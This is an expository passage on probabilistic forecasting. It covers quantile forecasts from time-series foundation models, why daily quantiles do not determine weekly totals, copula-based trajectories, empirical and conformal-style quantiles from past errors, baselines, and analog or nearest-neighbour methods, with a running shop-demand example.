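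Direct quantiles need no conversion, but they cover only the levels used in training. Levels in between can be interpolated. For example, a straight line between the median of 100 and the 90% quantile of 130 puts the 75% quantile at about 119. The output does not determine the 95% quantile, which is above the highest trained level. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) recommends retraining a model at the extreme levels rather than extrapolating to them.

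Sundial learns to turn random noise into a possible trajectory over the whole horizon. *PathFM* (2026) presents a newer generator that covers several series together. Sorting the sampled values at each lead time gives the quantiles. Extreme quantiles need many samples, since with 100 trajectories the 99% quantile depends on the one or two highest values.

These groups overlap. Chronos-T5, an earlier Chronos model, outputs probabilities over bins for one step, samples a value, and feeds it back in to predict the next step. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* therefore groups it with the models that output bins, while Perez-Diaz and colleagues count it as a trajectory model. A parametric model that feeds its samples back in also produces trajectories, and its distribution at later steps may no longer belong to the original parametric family.

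Several developers have switched to models that output quantiles directly. The Chronos developers did so with Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, which they report are more accurate and much faster. Moirai 1.0 output a mixture of distributions, and when Liu and colleagues replaced it with quantiles, the CRPS improved from 0.58 to 0.553. *Toto 2.0* (2026) introduced the successor to Toto 1.0, and its training recipe, as reproduced in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), uses pinball loss over nine quantiles. The form of the output may matter little for calibration. When Adler and colleagues attached different outputs to the same pretrained networks, only the plain normal distribution did clearly worse. But a model that outputs quantiles for each lead loses information about how values on different days depend on each other.

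### Quantiles for each day do not describe the week

Suppose the shop receives one delivery to cover two days. Demand on each day is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the days are independent. The 90% quantile for each day is 125.63, and the two add up to 251.26. But the total has a standard deviation of 20 × √2 = 28.3, so its 90% quantile is 200 + 1.28 × 28.3 = 236.2. An order of 251 would cover demand 96.5% of the time, and the shop would buy about 15 more units than it needs for 90% coverage. The sum of the quantiles is too high because independent days are seldom both very busy.

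With other kinds of dependence, the answer changes while the daily quantiles stay exactly the same:

| How the two days are related | 90% quantile of each day | 90% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| They move in exactly opposite directions | 125.6 | 200.0 |
| Independent | 125.6 | 236.2 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 125.6 | 244.4 |
| They move exactly together | 125.6 | 251.3 |

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that, for any continuous distributions at two or more leads, there are different joint distributions that match them at every lead but give different probabilities for events that involve the whole path. More accurate daily quantiles therefore cannot determine those probabilities.

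Dependence between days also changes the chance that all of a week's intervals contain the actual demand. For seven daily 90% intervals, that chance is 48% if the days are independent and 90% if demand moves exactly together, because then either all the intervals contain it or none do. If the days are independent, containing the whole week with 90% probability requires 98.5% intervals, which are about one and a half times as wide for normal distributions. A model whose quantiles run only from 10% to 90% does not provide the quantiles needed for these intervals.

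### Which decisions need trajectories

Perez-Diaz and colleagues work out which form of forecast each of six common forecasting tasks requires. Quantiles for each lead time are enough when a decision depends on one time step at a time. For example, a shop may order fresh stock every morning, or a factory may sound an alarm when the furnace temperature leaves its expected range for that minute.

The other five tasks involve several steps together:

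- **Totals over a period.** A retailer stocking up for a seven-day promotion needs a quantile of the week's total demand.
- **Other events that depend on the whole path.** A bank may want the probability that losses over five trading days exceed a limit.
- **Crossing a threshold, and staying beyond it.** A maintenance team needs to know when vibration will first exceed a safe level, and a health agency how long pollution will stay above the legal limit.
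- **A band for the whole path.** A dam manager may need a range that contains the river's flow on all of the next seven days.
- **Scenarios.** A metro operator can test its timetable against possible days of passenger traffic.

With trajectories, the shop can find each of these by counting. To find the 90% quantile of weekly demand, it adds up the seven days of demand in each of its 100 trajectories and takes the 90th lowest total. To find the chance of running out before Friday's delivery, it counts the trajectories in which demand uses up the stock before then.

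Assuming instead that days are independent can be as misleading here as it is for a week of intervals. If high days tend to follow high days, for example, this assumption makes busy spells look shorter than they are.

The expected total is the exception, because it equals the sum of the steps' means however the steps depend on each other. When Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend scores, they list totals among the tasks that need only a distribution for each step. That is true of the expected total but, by their own earlier argument, not of the total's quantiles.

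The survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues lists 53 forecasting models up to October 2025, and only 11 of them produce trajectories in their published form. The count of 11 is somewhat low because the survey classes Toto as parametric, although Toto samples trajectories when it forecasts recursively.

### Building trajectories from quantiles

A forecaster with quantiles for each day can turn them into trajectories by assuming how the days depend on one another. Drawing each day independently takes almost no computing but produces jagged, unrealistic paths. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian copula, which links the days without changing the distribution for any one of them.

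For two days with a correlation of 0.5, the method draws two standard normal numbers with that correlation, say 1.0 and 0.4, and converts them to probabilities, 84% and 66%. It then takes the 84% quantile of the first day's forecast and the 66% quantile of the second day's. With the normal distributions from the delivery example, this gives a trajectory of 120 units followed by 108. Other draws give other trajectories, and the forecasting model needs to run only once for all of them.

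On a collection of daily series with 14 leads, this method was 3.7 times faster than recursive sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times faster for TiRex and 100 times faster for TimesFM. Its dependence between days was about as realistic or more so, and its forecasts for individual days were better at long leads. Baron and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding accumulated errors.

Their method sets the correlation between neighbouring leads to the correlation between neighbouring past values and lets it decay with distance. This only roughly approximates the dependence between forecast errors, which the copula should represent. In the earlier example, where demand changes by a random amount each day, neighbouring past values have a correlation close to 1, so the method would treat errors across the whole week as strongly correlated. The true correlation between the errors at leads 1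 and 7 is only 0.38, so the forecast for the weekly total would be too wide. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) also considers dependence between several series, which adds more correlations to estimate.

Omari, Khoury and Schuster (2026), in *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting*, rely on a diffusion model for the dependence between leads. The model generates trajectories by removing noise in many small steps, and quantiles from a separate model guide each step. This guidance improved the diffusion model's CRPS on all eight datasets, by up to about 35%. CRPS is computed separately for each lead, so it cannot show whether the trajectories became more realistic. Omari and colleagues also trained a simple forecasting model on the generated trajectories and tested it on real data. Guidance improved its results on six of the eight datasets.

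Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise checking any such construction against held-out past trajectories, using a score that compares whole paths. If the dependence is unknown or keeps changing, they recommend a model that produces trajectories directly.

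## Computing quantiles from past outcomes and past errors

The shop can also get quantiles for each lead without training a quantile model. It sorts either past demand or the errors of past forecasts and reads the quantiles off the sorted list.

### From past values to past errors

The simplest method computes quantiles from all past daily demand and uses them as the forecast for every lead time. It assumes that future demand has the same distribution as past demand, so it fails when demand has a trend. Suppose average demand rose steadily from 80 to 120 over the past year, with normal daily variation around the trend and a standard deviation of 10. The 90% quantile of the year's values is 120, but average demand is now also 120, so a shop that ordered 120 units a day would run out on half of all days.

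Using only past values from the same season, weekday or hour accounts for regular patterns in both level and spread. For Thursday, the shop would use past Thursdays. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting approaches for extreme NO2 episodes*, forecast hourly nitrogen dioxide at a station in Madrid, where readings are both higher and more variable in the morning and evening peaks. This method leaves fewer values to work with, since a year has only 52 Thursdays, and a trend still distorts the quantiles.

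To follow a trend, the shop can start from a point forecast and add the quantiles of that forecast's past errors, where an error is demand minus forecast. If the point forecast for Thursday is 100 and the 90% quantile of past errors is 30, the 90% quantile for Thursday is 130. The method assumes that the errors keep the same distribution, even if demand does not. It also removes a constant bias. If forecasts have been 5 units too low on average, the errors centre on 5, and every quantile moves up by 5.

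Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte tried both approaches with methods that build a distribution from similar past hours. Using the errors of a linear forecast instead of raw readings lowered the CRPS from 10.7 to 10.0 for nearest neighbours and from 12.2 to 10.4 for random forests. Boosted trees scored 9.5 either way, which Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte attribute to the trees' ability to learn the linear pattern without help.

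Each lead needs its own list of errors. In the earlier example where demand changes by a random amount each day, an 80% interval built from one-day errors would cover only 37% of outcomes a week ahead. Errors at longer leads also come from older forecasts. On Monday evening, the newest lead-1 error comes from Sunday's forecast, while the newest lead-7 error comes from the previous Monday's.

Changing variance is harder to spot because overall coverage can still be correct. Suppose errors are normal, with standard deviation 10 on half the days and 30 on the other half. The 90% quantile of the pooled errors is about 26, which covers 99.5% of the calm days and 80.5% of the volatile ones. If errors grow with demand, the shop can record them as percentages of the forecast. A 30% error then adds 30 units to a forecast of 100 and 60 units to a forecast of 200.

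The errors must also come from forecasts of days the model had not seen. A model fits its training data more closely than it predicts new days, so its training errors are too small. Suppose a linear regression with 20 coefficients is fitted to 100 days of data whose noise has a standard deviation of 20. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 18 on the training days and about 22 on new days, so an 80% interval built from the training errors would cover roughly 70% of new outcomes. *KReF* (Zhang and Su, 2026) avoids this problem by storing each forecast quantile when it is issued and computing its error once the outcome arrives.

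### Where the next value will rank

All of these methods rely on one fact about sorted lists. Suppose n past values and one future value are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, exchangeable values must share a distribution but don't have to be independent.

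If there are no ties, the future value is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The future value is below the j-th smallest past value exactly when its rank is j or lower, so

P(next value ≤ j-th smallest of n) = j/(n + 1).

The shape of the distribution does not matter. With ties, which are common when demand is counted in whole units, the probability is at least j/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves an exact version that breaks ties at random. Conformal adjustment, which corrects a model's quantiles using its past errors, relies on the same fact.

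Given 19 values, the next one has a 1/20 chance of falling at or below the smallest and a 19/20 chance of falling at or below the largest, so the smallest and largest bound a 90% interval.

By the same formula, the largest of n values reaches level n/(n + 1), so a 90% quantile needs at least 9 values, a 95% quantile 19 and a 99% quantile 99. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) handles shorter lists by adding an imaginary value at infinity before taking the quantile. The 99% quantile of 19 values is then infinite, which is correct if the forecaster assumes nothing about the tail. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the epidemic in the United States, asked teams for quantiles from 1% to 99%. For a weekly series, the 99 values needed for the 99% quantile take almost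 two years to collect.

### Nineteen errors at lead 3

Suppose the shop has these 19 errors from past three-day-ahead forecasts, sorted from lowest to highest:

−27, −20, −17, −14, −12, −9, −7, −4, −2, 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 23, 30, 42.

For level τ, the shop takes the error in position (n + 1)τ, which here is 20τ. The 10% quantile is the 2nd error (−20), the median is the 10th (0), and the 90% quantile is the 18th (30). Adding these errors to Thursday's point forecast of 100 gives quantiles of 80, 100 and 130. The smallest and largest errors give a 90% interval from 73 to 142.

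If the shop forecasts every evening, the periods covered by consecutive lead-3 errors overlap. An unexpected rise in demand that starts on Tuesday and lasts through the week affects the errors of the forecasts issued on Saturday, Sunday and Monday for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday respectively. Neighbouring errors are therefore more alike than distant ones, so the 19 errors are not exchangeable and contain less information than 19 errors from non-overlapping periods. Using forecasts issued three days apart avoids the overlap, but the shop then needs about eight weeks of records to collect 19 errors.

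### Why software gives different answers

A statistics package may not give 30 as the 90% quantile of the same 19 errors, because packages define quantiles differently. Hyndman and Fan (1996), in *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*, compared the definitions in common use and argued for a single standard. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) describes nine definitions. Three use a rounding rule to pick or average values from the data, and six interpolate between neighbouring values. MIT's *Order Statistics, Quantiles, and Sample Quantiles* (2015) lists seven different definitions from six textbooks.

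The interpolating definitions differ in the probability they assign to the k-th of n sorted values. The table shows Thursday's forecast computed with five definitions from R Documentation's *Sample Quantiles*.

| Definition in R | Probability attached to the k-th value | 90% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | k/n, without interpolation | 130.0 | 142.0 |
| Type 4 | k/n | 123.7 | 130.6 |
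| Type 6 | k/(n + 1) | 130.0 | 142.0 |
| Type 7, the default | (k − 1)/(n − 1) | 124.4 | 131.2 |
| Type 8 | (k − ⅓)/(n + ⅓) | 128.1 | 138.4 |

R's default method treats the largest past value as the 100% quantile, which implies that no future value can exceed it. Its 90% interval for Thursday is 79.3 to 131.2, only slightly wider than the range given by the second-smallest and second-largest errors, 80 to 130, which contains the next outcome 80% of the time.

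Makkonen and Pajari (2014), in *Defining Sample Quantiles by the True Rank Probability*, argue that type 6 should be the standard because it matches the j/(n + 1) result. Hyndman and Fan recommend type 8, whose estimates are about equally likely to be above or below the true quantile. But as with errors in regression coefficients, a 90% quantile that is too high as often as it is too low covers slightly less than 90% of outcomes on average. Type 6 suits forecasting better because a forecaster wants the next outcome to fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. Makkonen and Pajari also call comparisons of the definitions irrelevant because the rank probabilities are exact, but those probabilities are exact only at the listed values, and type 6 has to interpolate between them.

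The choice of definition matters only when the values around the quantile are far apart, as they are in short lists and far out in the tail. At the 90% level, types 6 and 7 always differ by 0.8 of the gap between two neighbouring values, however long the list. That gap is 7 units with 19 errors and would be a small fraction of a unit with 1,900. No definition can return a value above the largest one on the list, so software will return 42 or less for the 99% quantile of these errors, without warning that the list is too short.

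### How far off an empirical quantile can be

The j/(n + 1) result is an average over all the lists the shop might have collected. The quantile from any one list will cover more or less than that. MIT's notes show how to find the spread when the values are independent and come from a continuous distribution. The j-th smallest value is at or below x when at least j of the n values are, which is a binomial probability. It follows that the true coverage of the j-th smallest value has a beta distribution with mean j/(n + 1) and variance

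j(n + 1 − j) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The 18th smallest of 19 past errors has a mean coverage of 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Coverage for the interval from the smallest error to the largest has the same mean and standard deviation, and there is about an 8% chance that the interval covers less than 80% of future outcomes.

To express this uncertainty in units of demand, divide by the density f, which measures how closely values cluster around the quantile q. For large n, the variance of the empirical quantile is approximately

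τ(1 − τ) / (n · f(q)²).

The table gives the square root of this variance for 100 independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20.

| Level | Standard error in probability | Density at the quantile | Standard error in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.0199 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.0088 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 0.0052 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 0.0013 | 7.5 |

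The error in probability shrinks towards the tail, but the density shrinks faster, so the error in the data's units grows. The 99% quantile would need almost 900 values to be as precise as the median is with 100. The formula is also rough at 99%, where the estimate is essentially the largest of the 100 values.

Errors are usually large in the tails, but not always. If values are spread evenly between two limits, the density is the same everywhere, and the extreme quantiles are the easiest to estimate. For a 90% interval computed from 19 such values, Zhang and Su calculate that the expected pinball loss of the two ends is only 1/21, or about 5%, higher than with the true quantiles. In most real demand, large values are rare and scattered, so the shop should expect a bigger loss.

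The variance formula also fails when only a few distinct values are possible, as for a product that sells zero to three units a day. Ma, Genton and Parzen (2009), in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*, show that ordinary sample quantiles of such data don't become normally distributed as the list grows, and propose another definition under which they do.

### The baseline to beat

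Quantiles of past values and errors are the natural baseline for any forecasting model. They take minutes to compute and use only the series itself, so the extra complexity of a model that scores worse is not justified. A baseline also makes scores easier to interpret, because an average loss of 30 may be excellent for one series and poor for another.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub ran such a baseline alongside the forecasts it collected. Its median for weekly deaths was the latest week's count, and its spread came from past week-to-week changes, which are the errors of always forecasting the previous week's count. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent baseline for influenza, which uses each past change with both signs. A rise of 40 counts as both +40 and −40, which keeps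 the median at the latest count.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the baseline with 27 other models over 79 weeks. It used the weighted interval score, which is twice the average pinball loss over the 23 quantiles that each team submitted. Eighteen of the 27 models beat the baseline. The best, an ensemble of all the eligible forecasts, had a score 39% lower than the baseline's, while one model's score was more than three times the baseline's.

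The baseline was hardest to beat at short leads. Eleven models had a lower average score than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline was also better calibrated than most other models. Its 50% intervals contained 51% of outcomes. Its 95% intervals contained 88%, and only three models came closer to 95%. Its largest errors tended to follow weeks in which a state reported a backlog of deaths, because the baseline used that week's count as the median of its next forecast.

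Influenza was harder for this kind of baseline. In the 2024–25 season, its 95% intervals for state hospital admissions contained 77.8% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 36.5%. Its score was 66% higher than that of the ensemble in use at the time. Frutos and colleagues describe a season with several peaks and rapid changes, which probably explain much of the shortfall. During a surge, one large rise tends to follow another, but the list of past changes includes many small ones from quiet weeks. The changes are then not exchangeable, and the intervals are too narrow during surges, when they matter most.

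Even so, elaborate models often fail to beat simple historical baselines. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such baselines repeatedly outperformed more complex models, including some that used climate data, in the West Nile virus forecasting challenges that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran in 2020 and 2022. The paper's own four models of transmission in one Arizona county nearly always beat a historical baseline for human cases. For the share of mosquitoes infected, however, the two models that left out birds did worse than the baseline in all 15 years. Those two had fitted past human cases as well as the other two, so this weakness would have been easier to miss without a baseline.

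The shop should choose a baseline that already accounts for obvious patterns, because any model that uses the day of the week can easily beat the quantiles of all past demand. For Thursday's forecast, a harder baseline to beat is last Thursday's demand plus the quantiles of past changes from one Thursday to the next. The shop should compare the model with the baseline separately at each forecast lead time.

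## Computing quantiles from similar past trajectories

A forecast built from a list of all past errors gives every past day equal weight in predicting Thursday. If demand has been climbing for two weeks, the shop may forecast better by finding similar climbs in its records and looking at what followed them. Statisticians call this nearest-neighbour forecasting, and meteorologists call the similar past situations analogs.

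Using only similar past trajectories leaves fewer values to compute quantiles from, but it can still improve the forecast. Zhang and Su give an example with two equally common states. Outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the calm state, and between −2 and 2 in the volatile state. A forecaster who knows both distributions exactly but ignores the state can do no better than a 90% interval from −1.6 to 1.6 every time. A forecaster who uses just 19 past outcomes from the current state has a pinball loss 17% lower on average. In this example the current state can be observed, whereas the shop has to infer it from recent demand.

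### From windows to quantiles

The procedure compares windows, which are stretches of consecutive values such as the last 28 days of demand. For a single series, the retrieval stage of KReF, Zhang and Su's forecasting system, works like this:

1. Cut the history into windows of L values. Pair each window, ending at a past time u, with its future, which is the next H values. At forecast origin t, use only windows with u + H ≤ t.
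2. Compute each window's mean m_u and standard deviation s_u, and normalise its future: v_u(h) = (y(u + h) − m_u) / s_u at lead h.
3. Normalise the windows themselves in the same way and describe each one by a list of features. Compute the similarity a_u between each past window's features and those of the latest window.
4. Keep the k most similar windows, the nearest neighbours.
5. Give each neighbour the weight w_u = exp(a_u/θ) / Σ exp(a_v/θ), where the sum runs over all k neighbours.
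6. At each lead h, let G_h(z) be the total weight of the neighbours with v_u(h) ≤ z. The normalised τ-quantile is the smallest z for which G_h(z) ≥ τ.
7. Convert it to present units: m_t + s_t · z.

KReF's features can be either summaries of the window, such as its latest value and the average and slope of its last 24 values, or 512 random combinations of the window's values. The similarity between two windows is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The temperature θ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest neighbours.

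Normalising lets the shop learn from periods when demand was at a different level. Suppose one past window had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and demand three days later was 75. The normalised future is (75 − 60)/10 = 1.5. If the latest window has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, this neighbour contributes 100 + 1.5 × 20 = 130. If a product sold the same number every day in a window, the standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so KReF replaces any standard deviation of 0.01 or less with 1.

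### Nine neighbours at lead 3

Suppose the search on Monday evening finds nine neighbours. The table lists their normalised futures at lead 3 in sorted order, with the demand each implies for Thursday.

| Normalised | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 84 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 102 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 130 |

With equal weights, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 84, 102 and 130, the 1st, 5th and 9th values. This agrees with the (n + 1)τ rule for past errors, since n + 1 is 10. KReF's rule in step 6 does not always agree with the (n + 1)τ rule. With ten equally weighted neighbours, KReF would return the 9th value as the 90% quantile, but a new outcome from the same distribution would fall at or below that value only 82% of the time (9/11). With 100 neighbours the figure is 89%, so the difference matters only when k is small.

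Suppose three of the nine neighbours, those at 102, 112 and 118, have a similarity of 0.95 and the other six have 0.85. With θ = 0.1, each of the three gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of each of the other six, or 19% of the total weight against 7%. The quantiles become 90, 106 and 118, and the 80% interval shrinks from 46 units to 28. This is a gain in sharpness if the closer neighbours are more informative. Otherwise, the new interval covers only 60% of outcomes, because it runs from the 2nd of the nine values to the 8th.

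Each neighbour's rescaled future is also a trajectory, so its days can be summed to give a weekly total. The nine totals then give quantiles for the week without a separate model of how the days depend on each other. This works only if the same neighbours are used for every lead time.

### How many neighbours, and how long a window

Using too few neighbours makes the quantile estimates noisy, but adding more eventually brings in situations unlike the present. Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 days, with temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 30 degrees. Demand rises by 4 units per degree and varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 20. If tomorrow will be 15 degrees and expected demand is 100, the correct 90% quantile is 125.6.

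| Neighbours | Temperatures included | Typical chance error in the 90% quantile | Error from including unlike days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.3 degrees | 12 units | 0 |
| 99 | 3 degrees | 3.5 units | 0.4 units too high |
| 499 | 15 degrees | 1.9 units | 8.7 units too high |
| 999 | 30 degrees | 1.8 units | 27.3 units too high |

About 100 neighbours is a good choice here. With 999, the shop again uses its whole history, and its 90% quantile would cover 99.6% of days at 15 degrees. The best k depends on how quickly outcomes change with the features, so a forecaster has to test several values on past data. KReF tries values from 20 to 1,000.

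Zhang and Su choose k and θ by the squared error of the neighbours' weighted mean. That score does not measure whether the spread is right, so pinball loss is a better choice for forecasting quantiles.

The window has to be long enough to show the patterns that matter. A three-day window can't show the shop's weekly cycle, so the shop would need to add the day of the week as a feature or compare only windows that end on a Monday. But short windows generally gave more accurate forecasts in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters* (Simon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tried windows from 96 seconds to 24 hours on spacecraft readings of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. The paper settled on 192 seconds, or eight readings. Its distance measure gives every reading in the window the same weight, so in a 24-hour window the latest readings have almost no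 influence on the choice of neighbours.

They also chose 30 neighbours, where earlier solar wind studies had used 50 and 100. The error of the neighbours' average generally fell as they added neighbours, up to 2,000, but the averaged forecast lost the rapid fluctuations of real solar wind. This loss comes from averaging, so it is not a reason to use few neighbours when computing quantiles.

### Combining many neighbour forecasts

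A forecaster does not have to settle on one window length and one k. Biau and Patra (2009), in *Sequential Quantile Prediction of Time Series*, run many nearest-neighbour predictors side by side, each with its own window length and number of neighbours, and average their quantiles. Each predictor's weight is proportional to

exp(−η × its total pinball loss so far),

where η controls how quickly the weights shift towards the predictors with the lowest losses. Suppose two predictors put the 90% quantile at 130 and 122, their total losses are 200 and 210, and η is 0.1. The first gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%, so the combined forecast is about 128.

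Biau and Patra prove that, as the series gets longer, the average pinball loss of this combination approaches the lowest that any forecaster could achieve from the series' own past. The proof does not assume a linear formula or any other particular form of dependence on past values. It does need these conditions:

- The series is stationary and ergodic, which means that its probabilities do not change over time and that one long record is enough to reveal them.
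- Its values have a finite variance.
- Two past windows are never exactly the same distance from the present one.
- Given the past, the distribution function of the next value rises everywhere, with no flat stretches.
- η shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate. After n observations, 1/√n works.

Stationarity is the hardest condition to meet in practice, since any lasting trend in demand violates it. Demand in whole units also violates the conditions on ties and flat stretches. The theorem covers only one-step-ahead forecasts and does not establish how much data the method needs to get close to the best possible loss.

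They tested the method on daily call volumes at 21 call centres, with about two years of data for each series. They combined 350 predictors, with windows of 1 to 14 days and 1 to 25 neighbours, and compared the combination with a linear quantile regression on the previous seven days.

| Quantile level | Pinball loss, combined neighbours | Pinball loss, linear quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.71 | 13.22 |
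| 50% | 24.05 | 29.16 |
| 90% | 12.27 | 19.31 |

The neighbours did much better at the upper two levels and slightly worse at the lowest. Their 10% quantile was also poorly calibrated. Judging by the reported figures, call volumes fell below it about 20% of the time, compared with 12% for the regression. A moving average of past values on the same weekday was a fairly strong baseline for point forecasts, with an average error of 54.1 calls against 48.1 for the combined median.

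### Analogs in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters usually have a physical model's forecasts as well as past observations, and the analog ensemble uses both. It finds past forecasts similar to the current one and uses the observations that followed them as a sample of possible outcomes. If the model forecasts wind of 8 metres per second, but the wind after similar forecasts was usually about 6, the sample will centre on 6. The method therefore corrects the model's systematic errors while estimating the uncertainty.

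Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, tested this method on wind speed and temperature at 550 stations in the United States, up to 48 hours ahead. They had 12 to 15 months of past forecasts and observations. Its probabilities were well calibrated, and its forecasts were at least as good as those from logistic regression, including a version applied to a 21-member ensemble of model runs. The analog ensemble needs only one run of the weather model, so it takes much less computation than running the model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

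The usual distance between the current forecast F and a past forecast A is

Σ (w_i / σ_i) · √( Σ (F_i(t + j) − A_i(t′ + j))² ).

The outer sum runs over weather variables i, such as wind speed and pressure, and the inner sum runs over a few time steps j around the time being forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation σ_i puts the variables on a common scale, and the weight w_i reflects how much variable i matters.

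The search runs separately for each location and each lead. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (Hu, Cervone and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier estimate that finding good analogs would take 10³⁰ years of records. Matching a few variables at one place over a few hours is far easier, and a few years of records can be enough. But the neighbours at different leads may come from different dates, so they do not form trajectories.

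### Fixed or learned similarity

Adding features makes close neighbours harder to find. Suppose a shop's 1,000 past days are spread evenly over the range of every feature. With one feature, the nearest ten days span 1% of its range. With five independent features, they span about 40% of the range of each, and with ten, about 63%. Features weakly related to the outcome make this worse because they increase the distance to relevant days.

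Hu and colleagues compared three ways of measuring similarity for forecasts of sunlight and wind across Pennsylvania, using 11 analogs for each. The first gave equal weights to 227 variables from the weather model. The second used five variables and chose their weights by trying every combination in steps of 0.1. The third used a neural network to condense the 227 variables into 20 features. To train it, they treated two forecasts as similar if similar weather had followed them. The table shows the root mean squared error of the analogs' average on afternoons in 2019.

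| Method | Sunlight (W/m²) | Surface wind (m/s) | Wind at 80 metres (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model alone | 158.0 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Analogs, 227 equally weighted variables | 162.4 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Analogs, five tuned variables | 133.7 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Analogs, network trained on one location | 136.6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Analogs, network trained on 100 locations | 130.3 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

When all 227 variables had equal weights, the analog forecasts were worse than the weather model's own. The learned similarity was the most accurate, but only after training on many locations, and five well-chosen variables gave much of the same improvement. A shop with one series and a few years of data should therefore start with a handful of features and tune their weights.

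Random forests are another way to learn similarity. Each tree sorts past days into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, and a past day gets more weight the more often it shares a group with the present one. The forest then computes weighted quantiles of past outcomes, as in step 6 of the procedure. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, compared forests with analogs for six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations. The CRPS was 0.469 for the original weather forecasts, between 0.525 and 0.538 for four versions of the analog method, and 0.421 and 0.413 for two kinds of forest.

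The analogs were well calibrated but did worse at distinguishing wet periods from dry ones. Taillardat and colleagues suggest that four years of data may have been too little for the analogs, but the forests used the same four years, so the similarity measure probably matters too. Weighting the variables by their relevance improved the analogs' score only slightly.

### Problems in the archive

The condition u + H ≤ t in step 1 ensures that the archive of past windows contains only what the forecaster would have known at the origin. On Monday evening, with a seven-day horizon, the newest window the shop can use ended on the previous Monday, because the future of a window that ended last Tuesday includes tomorrow. The condition therefore excludes windows that ended in the most recent week, and with a horizon of 720 hours it would exclude those from the most recent month. A separate search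 for each lead would exclude fewer windows, since a lead-3 forecast needs only three days of each future, but the neighbours would then no longer supply whole trajectories.

Tests of analog methods often use looser rules. Taillardat and colleagues excluded only the day being forecast, so their analogs could come from later dates. Simon and colleagues forecast from 200 moments in 2004 and 2005 but searched data from before and after each one, up to 2009. Their rule also admits a window that ended only 192 seconds before the origin, just before the latest window began, so almost all of what followed it is the solar wind the method is supposed to predict. For forecasts of solar wind speed over about four days, they report that the analogs' average beat each of two simple baselines, the latest value and the long-run mean, at 66% of the test moments. This advantage could be smaller in real use.

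Overlapping windows are a subtler problem. Two 28-day windows that end on consecutive evenings share 27 days, so if one is a close match, the other usually is too. The shop's nine neighbours might be three runs of three consecutive evenings. In the extreme case where the futures within each run are identical, the largest of the nine values is the largest of only three distinct values, so it covers 75% of outcomes instead of 90%. Simon and colleagues found that most of the 500 analogs in a case study were small shifts of one another. With a reading every 24 seconds, 30 consecutive windows end within 12 minutes.

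KReF allows overlapping windows. A stricter method can keep only the best match from each episode, for example by requiring the neighbours to end at least one horizon apart. Three years of daily records contain more than 1,000 windows but only about 156 separate weeks, so a forecaster who applies this rule has to use either fewer neighbours or less similar ones.

The archive may also contain nothing like the present, but the search returns k neighbours however poor the match. Fanfarillo, Roozitalab and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models*, note that a weather archive needs to cover at least several months and all the relevant seasons. A longer archive takes more memory and slows each search, and old records can mislead if conditions have changed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the error with five tuned variables stopped falling after about four years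 of data, possibly because the weather model had changed over time. With the learned similarity, the error was still falling at eight years, though the differences were small.

Extreme situations are the hardest to match because nearly all their neighbours are less extreme. In the temperature example, the 99 days nearest to a 30-degree day all lie between 27 and 30 degrees, and their average demand is 6 units too low. Like any empirical quantile, the forecast also can't exceed the largest value it is computed from, though normalising can raise that value above any past outcome. Taillardat and colleagues avoided this limit by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the forests' output, which made the forecasts better at identifying rainfall above 15 millimetres.

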